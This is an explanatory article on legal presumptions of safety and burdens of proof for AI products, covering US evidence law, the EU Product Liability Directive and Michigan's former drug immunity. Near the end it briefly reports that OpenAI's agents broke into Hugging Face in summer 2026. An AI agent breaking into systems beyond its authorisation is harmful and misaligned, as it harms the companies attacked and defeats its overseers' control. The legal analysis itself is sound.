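# Legal presumptions of safety for AI systems and who bears the burden of rebuttal

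## What a legal presumption does

A legal presumption requires a court or regulator to treat one fact (the presumed fact) as true once somebody has proved another (the basic fact). If a sender proves that they posted a properly addressed letter, for example, a court will presume that it arrived. In the law of dangerous products, safety is hard to prove directly, so legislatures often presume it from something easier to prove, such as an official approval or compliance with a technical standard. Lawmakers and scholars have also proposed presumptions for artificial intelligence (AI), some to protect developers from lawsuits and others to help people injured by AI systems.

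In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes uses an app in which an AI model recommends insulin doses. One evening it recommends four times her usual dose. She takes it and spends a week in hospital. She sues the app's maker, claiming the app was defective. Her expert thinks the model misread an ordinary pattern in her glucose readings. The maker's expert blames a faulty sensor from another company. The judge, sitting without a jury, finds the two explanations equally likely.

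Without a presumption, the claimant loses because she has to convince the court and has not. Now suppose that, on the same facts, a statute presumes a defect whenever a recommended dose exceeds a published clinical limit. If that presumption only requires the maker to produce some evidence, the maker's expert has done so, and she still loses. If it requires the maker to convince the judge that the app was not defective, she wins. Suppose instead that the statute presumes every government-approved app free of defect and allows no proof otherwise. She then loses even if she has an internal message in which the maker's engineers described the fault.

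### Basic facts, presumed facts and two burdens

The California Evidence Code (2009) defines a presumption as an assumption of fact that the law requires, and an inference as a deduction that a person may reasonably draw. A judge who hears about the fourfold dose may infer a defect but doesn't have to. If the law presumes a defect from that evidence, the judge must assume there was one, at least until the other side responds.

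Most inferences never become presumptions. *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* (Broadfoot, 1993) lists four reasons that Edmund Morgan, an American evidence scholar of the 1930s, gave for turning an inference into a presumption. One is probability. The law presumes that a posted letter arrived because posted letters nearly always do. Another is procedural convenience. When two people die in the same accident and nobody can know who died first, the law presumes that they died together so that the court can settle the estate. A third, social policy, helps to explain why a child born during a marriage counts as a child of that marriage. The fourth, access to evidence, bears most directly on AI. When a parcel passes through several carriers and arrives broken, the law presumes that the last carrier broke it, because that carrier could have seen what happened and the customer could not. In the same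 way, the maker of the insulin app holds the model, the training records and the logs, while the patient has only a screenshot.

Makers have better access to the evidence, which is a reason to presume against them. A presumption in their favour needs another justification, usually probability (approved products mostly turn out to be safe) or policy (fear of lawsuits would keep useful products off the market).

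The effect of a presumption in a trial depends on which burden it moves. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. A party that fails to meet it loses before any jury deliberates. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party carrying it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In an ordinary injury claim, the claimant starts with both burdens.

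In theory, moving the burden of persuasion changes the outcome of a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Such ties are common when neither side can explain an accident, and even the maker of a large AI model may be unable to say why the model produced a given output.

### Two accounts of a rebuttable presumption

A rebuttable presumption is one that the other side may defeat with evidence. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about what happens to the presumption when the other side offers that evidence.

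James Thayer, a Harvard professor, held in 1898 that a presumption shifts only the burden of production. Under this "bursting bubble" theory, the presumption disappears once the opponent offers evidence against the presumed fact, and the jury weighs the evidence as if the presumption had never existed. Broadfoot gives the example of a man missing for seven years, whom the law presumes dead. If someone shows that he left home saying he would be away for ten years, the presumption disappears, and the jury weighs his long silence against his stated plan.

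Morgan thought this left presumptions far too weak, and the 1929 Rhode Island case *McIver v. Schwartz* illustrates his concern. An employee driving the defendant's car damaged the plaintiff's property. From those facts the law presumed that the employee was driving on the defendant's business, which would make the defendant liable. The defendant testified otherwise. Neither the judge nor the jury believed him, and the jury found for the plaintiff. But the state's supreme court set the verdict aside because the testimony had ended the presumption and the plaintiff had no other evidence on the point. Morgan proposed that presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion, so that an opponent whose evidence convinces nobody still loses. His critics replied that cases like *McIver* are rare.

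Under Thayer's account, testimony that a system worked as designed is enough to remove a presumption of defect, even if the judge gives it little weight. This may happen more often in cases against technology companies, because a firm with an engineering staff can nearly always find someone to give such testimony.

The US Congress had to choose between the two accounts when it enacted Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs presumptions in federal civil cases. The Supreme Court had proposed Morgan's version. The House of Representatives thought Morgan's version too strong and Thayer's too weak, so it voted for a compromise in which a presumption would still count as evidence for the jury to weigh after it had been contradicted. The Senate objected that a presumption is a way of handling evidence and cannot also be evidence. California had repealed a similar compromise after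 93 years. The Senate's version, which became law in 1975, requires the party facing the presumption to produce evidence to rebut it, but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party that had it at the start.

That is close to Thayer's view, except that, according to the congressional conference report, the judge may still tell the jury that it can infer the fact from the basic facts once contrary evidence is in, though no longer that it must presume it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) shows how far that inference helps a claimant. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, lost his job and sued for race discrimination. He proved the basic facts from which the law presumes discrimination. His employer answered with a list of rule violations, but the trial judge found that these were not the real reasons. Hicks still lost, because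 he had proved a campaign to get rid of him but not that race was the motive. An appeals court held that he was entitled to win once the judge had rejected the employer's reasons. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the presumption had dropped out when the employer produced its reasons, whether or not they were true. A judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may find discrimination but does not have to. This is more favorable to claimants than *McIver*, where the plaintiff could not keep a verdict already won, but the claimant still bears the risk of failing to persuade the judge or jury.

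Rule 301 would probably not decide the insulin case. Product injury claims in the United States mostly rest on state law, and under Rule 302 state law sets the effect of a presumption on a state-law claim even when a federal court hears it. States differ on what that effect is. Broadfoot counted about 24 with rules resembling either the draft or the final Rule 301, while Arizona had declined to adopt any rule and left lawyers to inconsistent case law. California uses both kinds of presumption and sorts them by purpose. Under section 604 of the California Evidence Code, a presumption that exists only to help decide the case at hand moves the burden of production. Under section 605, one that serves a wider public policy moves the burden of persuasion, and such policies include the security of people who entrust themselves or their property to others. Both sections were still in force in July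 2026. A legislature that writes "presumed" into an AI bill without defining its effect leaves the courts to decide which burden moves.

### Conclusive presumptions and their equivalents

A conclusive presumption, which no evidence can defeat, is a different kind of rule from a rebuttable one, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989) explains. California law conclusively presumed that a child born to a wife living with her husband was the husband's, provided that he was neither impotent nor sterile. Michael, who said he was the father of such a child, argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing to prove it. The plurality opinion answered that he had misunderstood the statute. Although worded as a rule about proof, it was a substantive rule that made biological fatherhood mostly irrelevant, so a hearing on that fact would not have helped him. On this view, a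 rule that irrebuttably presumes the husband to be the father is no different from a rule that refuses to recognise the other man, and anyone who objects has to challenge the policy itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), a challenge by coal companies to a compensation law for miners with black lung disease. Congress had irrebuttably presumed that miners with the advanced form of the disease were totally disabled. The Court upheld the provision because Congress could have ordered the companies to pay every such miner without using a presumption, so the wording made no difference.

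A statute that conclusively presumes approved insulin apps free of defect has the same legal effect as one that bars defect claims over those apps, but the second wording is easier to argue about.

Lawmakers can also create the effect of a presumption without using the word. An immunity shields the maker from liability however strong the evidence against it. An affirmative defence is a fact that the defendant must prove and that defeats the claim even if the claimant proves everything else. If that fact is government approval, proving approval has the same effect as proving the basic fact in a conclusive presumption. Preemption, the rule by which US federal law displaces state law, including state injury claims, can have the same result where a federal agency has already reviewed the product.

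The committee that drafted Rule 301 noticed how easily one device turns into another. In 1929 the Supreme Court had struck down a Georgia statute that presumed a railroad negligent when its train injured someone, partly because a collision alone proves nothing about anyone's negligence. The committee remarked that Georgia could have made the railroad's lack of negligence an affirmative defence, and the logical objection would have disappeared. (It suspected that the judges of 1929 would have found another objection.)

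Some presumptions can be rebutted only by certain people or with certain evidence. California's "conclusive" presumption of fatherhood could be rebutted with blood tests, but only some people could request them. The husband could do so within two years of the birth, as could the wife if the natural father had acknowledged the child in an affidavit, but the natural father could not. The black lung law instead limited the evidence, forbidding officials to reject a claim solely because a chest X-ray was clear. The companies argued that an X-ray was often their only evidence, so the limit made the presumptions irrebuttable in practice. The Court upheld it because Congress had good reason to doubt clear X-rays. In one study of some 200 miners whose X-ray records showed no disease, post-mortem examination found it in about a quarter. Someone had to bear the risk of error, and Congress had chosen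 the companies. A clean result from testing an AI system before release raises the same problem, since such tests also miss faults.

The table shows who wins the insulin case under each rule, assuming that the patient has proved the dose and the injury, that the patient and the maker have each proved any basic fact they need, and that the dose and the injury alone do not prove a defect.

| Rule of proof | Neither side brings further evidence | Evidence evenly balanced | Patient proves the defect |
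|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | Maker | Maker | Patient |
| Defect presumed, burden of production moves | Patient | Maker | Patient |
| Defect presumed, burden of persuasion moves | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| No defect presumed, rebuttable | Maker | Maker | Patient |
| No defect presumed, conclusive | Maker | Maker | Maker |

The first and fourth rows are identical. A claimant already carries both burdens, so a plain rebuttable presumption that the product was sound gives the maker almost nothing new. Such a presumption starts to matter when the statute adds something, such as a requirement for unusually strong rebuttal evidence or a limit on what evidence counts, or when it applies outside an injury trial.

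### Four facts called "safety", and three places to presume them

A proposal to presume an AI system "safe" may refer to any of four facts. The first is absence of defect, meaning that the product was as safe as the law requires. The second is conformity with legal requirements, meaning that the product met a set of rules, though those rules may be out of date or may not mention the fault that caused the injury. The third is that the maker took reasonable care, which a company can do and still sell a defective app, just as a careless company may sell one without defects. The fourth is that a computer worked reliably on a particular occasion. This tends to come up when one side relies on the computer's records, such as a log of the dose that an app recommended.

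None of these proves the others, and a loosely drafted presumption makes them easy to confuse. In the Georgia railroad case, for example, the plaintiff alleged both that the train driver's eyesight was too poor to see the truck on the crossing and that he saw it and failed to stop. The Rule 301 committee asked how one presumption of negligence could establish both. A court would face a similar problem with a presumption that a developer "acted safely."

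A presumption can operate in three settings, and its effect depends as much on the setting as on the fact presumed. The first is permission to sell. Where the law requires permission, the maker normally has to satisfy an authority before the first sale, so a presumption in the maker's favour spares it work. The second is enforcement, when the product is already on the market and a regulator wants to correct it, withdraw it or fine the maker. Here a presumption determines how much the regulator must find out before it can act. A presumption can also favour the authority. Arizona law presumed the state tax commission's valuations correct, so the mining company Phelps Dodge had to produce evidence to overturn one, which it did in 1945. The third setting is a court claim for compensation by an injured person.

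Many disputes in this field start when someone uses a finding from one setting in another. An authority that approves the insulin app has judged from earlier tests that it is acceptable for patients in general. Two years later, a court has to decide whether the app was defective when one woman followed its advice. The approval is some evidence on that question, but its weight depends on what the authority examined and what people have learned since.

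### Five questions for each law

The laws and proposals in the following sections differ in wording, country and the side they favour, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. What triggers the presumption? The basic fact may be a full official review or little more than the maker's own declaration. US constitutional law sets a low minimum for economic regulation, a rational connection between the basic fact and the presumed one. In *Usery* ten years' work in coal mines was enough to presume that mining had caused a miner's black lung.
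2. What is presumed? The answer should be one of the four facts above, and a law that leaves it unclear has a defect of its own.
3. Who must rebut? It may be the maker, a regulator or the injured person, and these differ enormously in money and in access to the system. California's fatherhood law is a warning here, since it gave the right of rebuttal to the married couple and withheld it from the man who wanted to use it.
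4. With what evidence? Both the amount and the kind matter. A right to rebut is worth little to someone who cannot obtain the only evidence the law will accept.
5. When does the presumption lapse? Inside a trial, Thayer and Morgan give the competing answers. Outside it, the question is whether a presumption that a maker earned on the day of release survives a software update or a run of injury reports. A late-appearing risk, meaning a hazard that testing before release did not reveal and that shows itself only in use, makes this question hard to avoid. The approval or the passed test remains a historical fact whatever happens afterwards, so a presumption that rests on it alone will continue after the product has turned out to be dangerous, unless the law provides some way for it to end.

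## The EU Product Liability Directive: when a court presumes a defect

Europe's new law on defective products contains several presumptions that a product was defective and none that it was sound. The law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. A directive binds the EU's member states, and each of them must pass a national act to carry it out. This one applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which left anything first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The EU corrected it in May 2026.)

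Liability under the directive is strict, so a maker that took reasonable care must still pay for the damage its defective product causes. Most of the argument in court will therefore be about whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm.

### What the directive covers

Software counts as a product under the directive. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles and guide courts in reading them, add that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The recitals of the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also class the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

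Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Financial loss on its own doesn't count, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable, even without fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for instance, makes customers bear the financial losses from its AI agent, but a contract term that did the same for injuries would be void under the directive.

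Products on the market before the cut-off stay under the 1985 rules. This may matter less for AI, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, and an update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification. An agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules when its maker replaces the model inside it.

### An invented claim

Suppose Jonas, who lives in Cologne, subscribes in January 2027 to a home AI agent released that month. The agent runs on its maker's servers and controls his heating, door locks and electric hob. In March the maker installs a new AI model through an update. One evening in April Jonas tells the agent he has to get up early the next day, then goes to bed. At three in the morning the hob heats up and sets fire to a chopping board he left on it. The fire burns his hands and destroys most of his kitchen. His expert thinks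 the agent treated the remark as a request to start breakfast. The maker's expert suspects a faulty switch in the hob, which another company made.

Article 10(1) initially puts the whole burden of proof on Jonas, who must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them to the standard his national courts apply. He can easily prove the damage with his hospital records and a builder's estimate. For the defect, he must show that the agent did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals make this an objective test about the public at large, so it doesn't matter that Jonas was unusually trusting. They also rule out avoiding liability by listing every conceivable side effect, which suggests that a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the maker.

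Jonas can't see inside the agent, so he will probably need one of the presumptions in the rest of Article 10.

| What establishes the presumption | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
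| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

### Disclosure, and the price of refusing it

Article 9 lets a claimant obtain evidence from the maker once a case has begun. Jonas must first present enough facts to make his claim plausible. A fire investigator's report that places the origin at the hob and a screenshot showing that the agent was active at three would probably be enough. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the commands the agent sent that night, the test results for the March update and reports of similar incidents in other homes.

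A court may require the maker to present evidence in an understandable form, and according to the recitals the maker may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it holds. Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three Reed Smith lawyers who have tracked the national laws. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, though, and a court can keep trade secrets confidential, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The maker can also ask for Jonas's evidence, including his messages to the agent, if the maker shows that it needs this evidence for its defence.

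If the maker fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The law does this because the maker has better access to the evidence, which is also why it presumes that the last carrier of a broken parcel damaged it. The presumption also gives the maker a reason to cooperate, since the claimant can rely on it if the maker withholds a damaging log.

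But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the maker never recorded the agent's commands, it has no record to disclose, so on the wording of Article 9 it hasn't breached the duty. The maker may also rent its AI model from a larger developer that holds the detailed records. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so whether Jonas can obtain those records depends on national law. He could also sue the developer, because the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product, but he would first need a plausible case that the component was defective.

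### Breach of a safety requirement

Jonas can also obtain the presumption by showing that the agent did not meet a mandatory safety requirement that lawmakers intended to protect against the risk of the damage he suffered. A breach of packaging waste rules, for example, would not count. This route suits claimants who can't explain a failure, because a missing safeguard is often easier to prove than a fault in a model.

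In April 2027, though, Jonas would struggle to find a requirement to cite. The EU AI Act contains detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management and automatic record-keeping. But an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), has postponed them, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. A general household agent may not count as high-risk anyway. Jonas also cannot rely on the maker's departure from a harmonised standard, because such standards are voluntary. Following one brings a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which is different from absence of defect.

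Other EU laws do little to fill the gap. The recitals mention the general product safety regulation, which requires consumer products to be safe. Relying on such a broad requirement would be nearly circular, because Jonas would have to prove that the agent was unsafe before the court would presume it was defective. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announces that the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has imposed reporting duties since 11 September 2026. A maker that reported a security flaw late would have broken a mandatory rule, but lawmakers almost certainly did not write that rule to prevent kitchen fires.

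The postponement also weakens disclosure. According to the recitals, a product without the logging functions required by law breaches a safety requirement, so its maker would face a presumption of defect for keeping no records. That would close the gap in Article 9 for high-risk AI systems, but only once the duty to keep records applies to them.

### Obvious malfunction

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. The defect is evident, so under the directive the claimant does not have to hire an expert to prove it.

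Some failures of AI systems are obvious in this sense. If the agent had turned the hob on and off two hundred times in a minute, Jonas could rely on this presumption. But heating a hob at three in the morning for someone who mentioned an early start looks like a bad decision, and the maker will say that other customers do want breakfast at four. The maker also disputes that the agent sent the command at all, whereas the recitals concern cases where nobody disputes the defect. As AI systems take on tasks requiring more discretion, fewer of their mistakes will be obvious. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the German courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

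### Presumed causation

Even if Jonas proves a defect, he must still show that it caused the hob to switch on. Article 10(3) lets the court presume this link if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect. According to the recitals, courts are to judge this mainly from similar cases. If investigators have traced several kitchen fires to agents that switched on hobs unprompted, the court should presume that this fire had the same cause.

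A new type of product has no such history, so this rule helps its earliest victims least. The rule is also hard to apply when the court presumes that the agent was defective because the maker refused disclosure. The court still doesn't know what the defect was, so it can hardly decide which kinds of damage are typical of it. Jonas would then need the separate presumption for complex cases to connect the agent to the fire.

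### Technically complex cases

Courts are most likely to decide claims over AI under Article 10(4), which applies when the maker has disclosed its evidence and the claimant still can't prove the case. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

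Jonas should have little trouble meeting the first condition. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claim that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of a complex causal link. He has to argue, but not prove, that the difficulties are excessive, and he doesn't have to explain what about the agent makes the proof hard. The maker can reply that the logs settle the matter. If they record a plain instruction from the agent to the hob at 2.58, the causal link is no longer difficult to prove, but Jonas would then hardly need the presumption.

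For the second condition he needs evidence, such as the agent's activity that night, his expert's reading of the conversation and perhaps two similar complaints from other customers. The directive doesn't define "likely". The recitals explain only that the standard of proof is lower than the usual one in national courts, which often require a high degree of probability.

It matters a great deal how far "likely" falls below the usual standard of proof. Suppose it means more likely than not, and the court puts the chance that the agent was defective at 70 per cent. In a country whose courts require something close to certainty, Jonas can win only with the presumption. In Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, he would win with or without it. If the court finds the two experts equally convincing, as the judge did in the insulin case, he fails the second condition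 and loses in both countries. A court that took "likely" to mean a serious possibility would find that condition met even then.

### Rebuttal

Article 10(5) lets the maker rebut any of these presumptions. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence that takes, so national courts must choose between Thayer's and Morgan's accounts. If the maker only has to produce some contrary evidence, testimony from its expert on hob switches is enough. If it has to convince the court that the agent was not defective, it needs much stronger evidence, such as a complete command log with no instruction to the hob.

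The second reading, which moves the burden of persuasion, would have wider effects in Europe than the American debate suggests. Moving the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced if courts decide on the balance of probabilities, but in courts that require near certainty, it changes the result whenever neither side can meet that standard, which may be most cases involving AI systems.

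### The reversed-burden objection

Lawyers who defend manufacturers dislike Article 10. Lanphear and colleagues call its presumptions claimant-friendly. Taken to its conclusion, industry's complaint is that the complexity test effectively reverses the burden of proof. On this view, every product built on machine learning is complex, so the first condition excludes almost no claimants. The second requires a likelihood that a sympathetic judge can find in a serious injury and confident expert testimony. The maker must then prove that a system with billions of parameters had no relevant fault, which may be impossible even for the people who built it.

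The recitals' stated aim is to keep a fair division of risk "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", and Article 10(4) does differ from a reversal. Under a reversed burden, Jonas would prove the fire and the maker would have to prove that the agent was sound. Under Article 10(4), Jonas must first use the disclosed evidence to show that a defect is likely, and the maker can contest each step, including whether the difficulties of proof are excessive.

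That answer is sound on the directive's wording, but whether it holds in practice depends on what "likely" means and what the maker must show in rebuttal, both of which the directive leaves open. If courts take "likely" to mean more likely than not, the maker loses only when the evidence already points to its product, and its complaint is weak. If they accept a serious possibility and also require the maker to convince them of the opposite, a claimant with an even or slightly weaker case will win, and industry will have been right about the effect.

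Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which favours claimants because ordinary difficulties might then be enough. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this. It forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own unless it provides otherwise, and it makes no exception for this threshold.

### Defences and the moment of sale

A maker that can't rebut the presumption may still escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. Some depend on a party's role, such as when a distributor shows that it never supplied the product. Another applies when legal requirements themselves caused the defect, but a maker gets no defence merely from complying with every rule or obtaining every approval.

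The maker of an ordinary product can argue in its defence that the product was probably sound when it left the factory. A kettle maker isn't responsible for what ten years of limescale and careless handling do to a kettle. The maker of the home agent would like to argue similarly that the January version, which used an older model, never operated a hob unprompted.

Article 11(2) rules out this defence when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification. Under the directive, the ability to supply updates is enough on its own to count as control. The manufacturer installed the March model itself, so it is liable for defects in that model. It would also be liable if it had kept the January model and failed to fix a danger that emerged in February. According to the recitals,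 a manufacturer is not responsible when an owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied. This rarely happens with an agent that runs on the manufacturer's own servers.

The maker's control over a product also affects whether the product is defective. A court normally considers the safety people could expect when the product reached the market. If the maker kept control after that, the court also takes into account the moment when that control ended, which has not yet happened for a cloud service still in use.

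### The development-risk defence

The maker's best remaining argument is the development-risk defence, which frees it from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This is the defence most relevant to risks that appear late, and when it succeeds, the injured person bears the loss.

Under the recitals, the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so an obscure paper describing the fault could defeat it even if no engineer at the company had read it. Article 11 assesses that knowledge at the time when the product reached the market "or" during the period in which the maker controlled it. A maker might read this as a choice and pick January, when the product reached the market. One recital, however, mentions only the period of control, which fits better with the directive's treatment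 of an updatable product as a continuing responsibility. On that reading, a February report of a similar fire in another home would end the defence for a fire in April. No court has yet had to decide the question, since no product has come under the directive.

A harder question for AI is what "the defect" refers to. If it is the general tendency of language models to misread instructions, the defence fails almost automatically, because everyone in the industry knows about that tendency. If it is this model's specific tendency to treat a remark about an early start as permission to heat a hob, the maker can argue that no existing test would have found it. The recitals favour the claimant, since under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But that passage explains what counts as a defect, and Article 11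 contains no exception for learning systems.

Events after the sale can help a claimant without deciding the case. A court takes a recall into account, but under the recitals, a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect. Nor does a safer later version prove the earlier one defective. For products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may find a unit defective because another from the same production series was. This rule could become important for medical AI, because copies of one version of a model are more alike than any two pacemakers.

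The directive also sets time limits on claims. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years where an injury is slow to appear. Routine updates don't restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does.

If the agent's maker has no defence left, it may still argue that Jonas was partly to blame for leaving a chopping board on the hob, and a court can reduce his compensation for that. If the hob's manufacturer also contributed to the fire, that wouldn't reduce what the agent's maker owes Jonas. The agent's maker would have to pay him and then try to recover a share from the manufacturer.

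### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission originally planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that this one leaves out. In its explanation of the 2022 proposal, the Commission argued that victims of AI systems could face very high initial costs and much longer proceedings than other claimants. According to the recitals, reproduced by EUmonitor, the aim was to give these victims protection equivalent to that of people harmed without any AI involved.

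Under the proposal, a claimant would have had to show that somebody had broken a duty of care. National law would still have defined fault and causation, as the think tank cep noted. If the claimant proved the fault and showed that the AI system's output caused the damage, the main presumption would have let the court presume that the fault had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. Jonas would have gained little, since he would first have had to prove a fault, for instance that the maker skipped its safety tests in March. The patient in the insulin case might have gained nothing, because the proposal excluded AI systems that only give a person information on which to base a decision.

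The proposed AI Liability Directive would have mattered more to people whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory AI system. It would also have let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants, which the Product Liability Directive mostly forbids.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The argument revived in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This reply addresses a demand for regulation better than a demand for compensation, since the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages.

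Recent incidents have exposed gaps in the Product Liability Directive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies can't claim under the directive, and a developer has a defence if it had neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the current debate extends to harm during testing, before any commercial release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development for this reason.

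### How far the member states have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into force, and many will miss the date. In September, Lanphear and colleagues counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain and Greece, with no visible progress. Germany has since finished too. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian software maker, reports that the German parliament passed the act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four of the 27 states have therefore finished, and perhaps a few more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also aiming for the autumn.

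Most of the national texts keep the development-risk defence. Germany retains it, except for products of genetic engineering, so the maker in Jonas's case could use it. Hungary restricts it for medicines that patients take as instructed. Finland has long excluded the defence and will continue to, so if Jonas lived in Helsinki, the maker would pay even for a fault nobody could have found. These differences may lead to forum shopping, in which claimants sue in whichever country's rules suit them best, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

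None of these exceptions is specific to AI, but a country could create one. Article 18 allows new exclusions for particular categories of product if they serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. The country must notify the Commission and then wait up to six months.

EU law doesn't let individuals enforce a directive directly against a private company, so from 9 December, claimants in countries that haven't yet written this one into national law would have to rely on existing law. In Spain, for example, courts must interpret the current product liability law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but the new presumptions may not fit into it.

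## Michigan's drug law: when federal approval settled the question

Under the EU directive, official approval of a product gives its maker no defence. From March 1996 until February 2024, by contrast, Michigan courts had to reject almost any injury claim over a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. No other US state had so strong a rule, and the usual American rule is much closer to the EU's.

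### Compliance as evidence

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is an influential summary of state law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 4, a product that breaches a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that rule addresses. Compliance is evidence that a product is not defective, but it does not settle the question. The section in effect treats regulation as a minimum. A car with the required airbag, for example, may still be defective if the airbag is designed in a way that makes it inflate too late.

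Courts in technology cases mostly treat compliance this way. For *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) searched the Westlaw legal database and identified 107 decisions with relevant discussions of industry standards, on products from bicycle helmets to ladders. They found that compliance almost never decides a case and that a breach is rarely enough by itself. The second finding may seem to conflict with section 4, but that section concerns statutes and regulations, while many standards in the sample were voluntary ones from industry bodies. After the initial review of the cases, ChatGPT looked for further patterns and drafted the findings, which Hurwitz revised. The sample is decent evidence of which arguments courts accept, but it is not comprehensive, so it is poor evidence of how often each one wins.

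The reluctance to let standards decide cases goes back at least to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing radio weather warnings. Few tugs carried a working radio at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves weight because it reflects accumulated experience, and that customs around AI are too new to reflect much. They expect developers to cite voluntary frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's, as evidence of care, but not to gain immunity by following them.

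Some of the cases in their sample depended on when a standard was issued. In 2008 a federal appeals court let claimants use a standard newer than the machine to show that a safer design had been feasible. Mississippi's supreme court, however, refused in 2002 to accept a 1975 standard as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. A later standard can therefore help show what a maker could have done, but it is weak evidence of what the maker knew.

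Pennsylvania is stricter with manufacturers. Its supreme court held in 2023 that a manufacturer defending a design against a strict liability claim may not tell the jury that the product met government or industry standards, because such evidence shifts the jury's attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

### Two neighbouring subsections

Michigan departed from the ordinary rule in the other direction. FindLaw's 2022 copy of section 600.2946 of the Michigan Compiled Laws has one rule for products in general and another for drugs.

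| | Subsection (4) | Subsection (5), repealed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | All | Drugs |
| Basic fact | The aspect of the product that caused the harm met the relevant government safety standards or had an agency's approval | The FDA had approved the drug, and the drug and its label matched that approval |
| Date that counts | First sale | When the drug left the maker's control |
| Effect | The court presumes that the maker is not liable | The drug is not defective and the maker is not liable |
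| What defeats it | Rebuttal evidence of an unspecified kind and amount | Bribery of FDA staff, intentional deception that changed the FDA's decision, or a sale after the FDA had ordered the drug off the market |

Subsection (5) worked like a conclusive presumption with a few exceptions, though it didn't use the word "presumption". Michigan's supreme court called it "an absolute defense" in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). The Senate Fiscal Agency's nonpartisan analysis of the repeal, *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), notes that the subsection had a reputation as the strongest immunity of its kind in the country.

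Even the milder subsection (4) reverses the Restatement's rule that a breach proves more than compliance does. In Michigan, compliance raises a presumption in the maker's favor, but a breach raises no presumption that the maker was negligent.

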